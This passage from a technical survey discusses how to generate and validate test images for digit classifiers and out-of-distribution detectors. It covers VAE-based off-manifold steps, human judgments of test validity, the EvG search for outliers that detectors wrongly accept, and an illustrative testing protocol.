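| MNIST, search | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 310 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random codes | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 687 |
| Fashion-MNIST, search | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 542 |

Between a third and two-thirds of the apparent failures were bad tests rather than mistakes by the classifier. The search had a higher share of bad tests because classifiers tend to be uncertain about unrecognisable images.

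The random MNIST images also seem to have been easy. After near-duplicates were removed, the classifier failed on only about 0.3% of them, compared with 0.85% of real held-out digits. A VAE that mostly produces typical digits would have this effect.

The method did not work on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of airport runways, because the VAE could not produce realistic enough images. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble adapting another VAE-based generator to ImageNet. Even with a perfect decoder, on-manifold tests would not include smudges or damaged pixels.

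### Whether people accept generated tests

Riccio and Tonella checked automatic judgements of validity against human ones. They count an input as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. They recruited 220 people to name the class in images from five test generators, or to choose "none". Two people judged each image, and the analysis left out images on which they disagreed.

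The table gives the results for MNIST. SelfOracle is a second VAE-based validator, which rejects images with a large reconstruction error. The last column gives the share of valid tests that still had their original label, according to the human judges.

| Generator | Valid to people | Valid to the validator of Dola and colleagues | Valid to SelfOracle | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (alters pixels) | 81% | 35% | 35% | 92% |
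| DLFuzz (alters pixels) | 100% | 37% | 85% | 99% |
| Sinvad (alters latent codes) | 100% | 97% | 100% | 58% |
| Feature Perturbations (alters a generator's inner layers) | 99% | 90% | 100% | 54% |
| DeepJanus (alters pen strokes) | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

DeepXplore and DLFuzz often change background pixels, which are black in every real MNIST image. People ignored this faint noise, but the VAEs often rejected images because of it. A random normal step adds similar noise, so people would probably accept most of the resulting images as valid tests of a digit classifier. The human judgments also suggest that the 42% found by Dola and colleagues is too high by human standards, at least for DLFuzz.

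Sinvad and Feature Perturbations generate images that look like real digits, but often a different digit from the original. On house numbers, only 9% of Sinvad's valid tests kept their label.

On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image. The human judges agreed on ten of the Sinvad images, and they had rejected four of those as showing no real object. Riccio and Tonella think the VAEs had learned so many textures and other low-level features that they could reconstruct almost anything. Overall, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time.

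Selecting tests that a system fails increases the share of bad tests. *DILLEMA* (2025) alters photographs using a language model and a diffusion model. People correctly classified 99.7% of a random sample of its images, but considered valid only 82.7% of those that the classifier got wrong. Similarly, a tester who searches for off-manifold inputs that a detector accepts will find some that the detector is right to accept.

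Making tests more recognisable can also make them less varied. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pull a GAN's codes w towards their average w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged, and smaller values pull it further inward. On MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 tests at ψ = 1 and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6, while the measured visual difference between accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. With only 25 tests per setting, the size of the effect is uncertain.

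Filtering can also help. In *VLTest* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, 86.5% of altered images kept the expected answer. An automatic filter raised this to 95.4% but also discarded about 9% of the good images.

### Searching for outliers that a detector accepts

The studies above test classifiers. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, test detectors, with a method called EvG (Evaluation via Generation). It starts from images that are already unfamiliar and looks for variations that the detector mistakes for familiar ones. Because every variation is still an outlier, the right answer is always "reject". The method has four steps:

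1. Choose a function g that turns a short list of numbers z into an outlier. Yoon and colleagues tried three: one that rotates, shifts, scales and shears a real outlier (5 numbers in all), one that changes its colours (4 numbers), and a GAN trained on outliers (64 numbers).
2. Let f(x) be the detector's score, which is higher for more unusual images. Give each z a probability proportional to exp(−f(g(z))/T), so that outliers the detector finds familiar are the most likely. The constant T controls how strongly, and Yoon and colleagues set it to 1.
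3. Explore this distribution by making small random changes to z. Always keep a change that lowers the score, and keep one that raises it by an amount Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T).
4. After 2,000 changes, select the outlier with the lowest score found on the way.

Step 3 lets the search leave a dead end. With T = 1, for example, the search keeps about half of the changes that raise the score by 0.7. It needs only the detector's scores, not its gradients, but 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps require ten million runs of the detector. At the speeds that Yoon and colleagues report, these runs take about half an hour for the fastest detectors and three days for the slowest, not counting image generation.

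They tested 10 detectors that were already good at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, along with some weaker ones. The table gives the AUROC of four of them when house numbers are the outliers. Two of these, Outlier Exposure and the Mahalanobis detector, came up earlier. The other two are CSI, which compares features learned without labels, and GOOD, which has mathematical guarantees against very small pixel changes.

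| Detector | Ordinary house numbers | Rotated, shifted, scaled or sheared | Recoloured | Made by the GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| GOOD | 94.3% | 56.5% | 66.4% | 51.5% |

Three of these detectors score almost the same on ordinary house numbers but very differently on the generated ones. The last three columns use only the worst outlier from each search, so an AUROC near 50% doesn't mean that a detector performs at chance on typical outliers.

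Yoon and colleagues also took the outlier that each detector rated most familiar and ranked it among 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. When the outliers were GAN images of house numbers, the Mahalanobis detector rated only two photographs as more familiar than its worst outlier, while CSI rated 6,866 as more familiar. But CSI did much worse on GAN images of faces, where its AUROC fell to 48.4%.

An outlier that fools one detector often does not fool a detector of a different type. Outlier Exposure and CSI, for instance, each detected the outliers on which the other did worst. A fixed set of images made by attacking one detector can therefore make a different detector look safer than it is.

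Yoon and colleagues point out that EvG still depends on the outliers it starts from, so a perfect score would not show that a detector can detect every outlier. For some codes, the GAN produced noise instead of realistic images. Yoon and colleagues kept these images because they were clearly out of distribution.

EvG and normal steps are complementary. EvG's outliers start from house numbers or faces, so they don't show how a CIFAR-10 detector treats a slightly damaged photograph of a cat. One could replace g(z) with x + βv and search over the normal direction v, but the right answer would no longer be certain for short steps.

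### An illustrative test protocol

The following protocol is an illustration, not an established procedure. It measures how a detector's rejection rate changes as familiar images move away from the manifold.

1. Set aside familiar images that neither the detector nor the decoder has used. Use half of them to set the detector's threshold so that it accepts 95%.
2. For each image x in the other half, find the best-fitting code and the tangent directions. Use a decoder that played no part in building the detector.
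3. Choose a range of lengths β, from too small to matter up to the limit set by the distance between classes. For each length, make one random normal step, one isotropic step and one tangent step.
4. Clip and round all the images in the same way, and measure how far each has actually moved.
5. Plot the share of images that the detector rejects against this distance, with a separate curve for each kind of step.

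The best way to take the tangent step is to change the code and add the resulting change in the decoded image to x. The image then follows the curve of the surface and keeps any detail the decoder can't reproduce.

The tangent curve shows whether the detector reacts to any change, including familiar variation. The isotropic curve shows whether using the Jacobian improves on random directions, which is doubtful in pixel space.

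In the earlier example, a scanner adds a little Gaussian noise in each of 776 normal directions. Suppose also that the surface is flat, the detector measures the exact distance from it, and nothing is clipped or rounded. About 95% of unaltered images lie within 0.290 of the surface, so the detector rejects anything farther away. A normal step adds β² to the average squared distance, an isotropic step adds 0.99β², and a tangent step adds nothing.

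| β | Normal steps rejected | Isotropic steps rejected | Tangent steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 16% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 78% | 77% | 5% |
| 0.15 | over 99% | over 99% | 5% |

The normal and isotropic curves are so close that a tester would need tens of thousands of images to tell them apart. A real detector could give quite different curves. If all three rose together, the detector would be responding to any change and would probably reject unusual but genuine digits. If the normal curve stayed flat, the detector would miss faint noise at those distances.

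Random normal steps all look like static, so the tester should also include steps of the same lengths that make local marks, such as smudges and gaps in a stroke, and steps found by following the detector's gradient. The gradient-based steps need the most checking because they are the most likely to move along directions of real variation that the decoder has missed.

At some distances, it is also unclear whether the detector should accept or reject an image. Before running the test, the tester should choose two distances. The detector should accept images below the smaller one and reject images above the larger one, and the tester should not score images in between.

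A tester can't cover all of a 776-dimensional normal space, but can cover the main combinations of digit, step length and kind of step. Ten digits, eight lengths and five kinds of step (normal, isotropic, tangent, local and searched) give 400 combinations. Fifty images for each make 20,000 tests, which a small detector can process quickly. By counting the tests in each combination, the tester would find an obvious omission, such as having no smudged 7s, but not a type of defect they never thought of.

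None of this shows that the protocol's results predict how well detectors handle real unfamiliar images. To find out, one would run the protocol on about a dozen detectors and compare the resulting ranking with their ranking on such images. If the two rankings were unrelated, the seventh premise would not hold for testing.

### When one model both makes and judges the tests

Step 2 of the protocol requires a separate decoder because sharing the detector's decoder can make the test circular. Suppose the detector scores images by their distance from the manifold its decoder has learned, and the tester uses the same decoder to find the normals. A long enough step along a normal is then almost guaranteed to raise the score, even if the decoder has learned the wrong surface.

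In the earlier example of handwritten 1s, a decoder with a single latent number learned slant but not stroke thickness. A tester using this decoder might make a slightly thicker 1 and label it "reject". A detector based on the same decoder would reject it, and the tester would record a success, even though anyone looking at the image would see an ordinary 1.

The study by Dola and colleagues has a milder form of this problem. Their improved generator produces only valid tests, but they use the same VAE to guide the generator and to determine validity. They acknowledge that validity here is relative to the VAE.

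They also repeated their check of the three original generators with PixelCNN++, a different type of generative model, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The VAE and PixelCNN++ both rejected all of DeepConcolic's tests as invalid, but their results for DLFuzz on MNIST differed sharply. The VAE rejected 36–46% of DLFuzz's tests for three of the classifiers and under 1% for the fourth, whereas PixelCNN++ rejected every test. Both models had separated real digits from clothes almost perfectly, so success on that easy task evidently doesn't show that a model can correctly classify a slightly altered digit as valid or invalid.

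A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Riccio and Tonella's two validators were both VAEs trained on the same images, and on ImageNet they made exactly the same errors. For off-manifold tests, one could compute the normals with a VAE, check the results with a diffusion model, and report separately the tests on which the two disagree. Even different types of model can make the same mistakes if they are trained on the same data.

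Human judges don't depend on either model. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes manual inspection of generated images as common, and *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) had 364 participants judge tests from VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. Studies usually show each image to two people and include an obvious image to catch careless answers. In *VLTest*, a third person settled disagreements. Byun and colleagues needed about two seconds per image, so one person could check all 20,000 tests in the illustration in about 11 hours, or a random sample of 500 in under 20 minutes.

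People can judge whether an image still shows a 3, but not whether a particular scanner could have produced it. Nobody can see a random step of length 0.1, although the ideal detector in the worked example rejects 78% of such images. For steps this short, the right answer has to come from measurements of the equipment, such as repeated scans of the same page.
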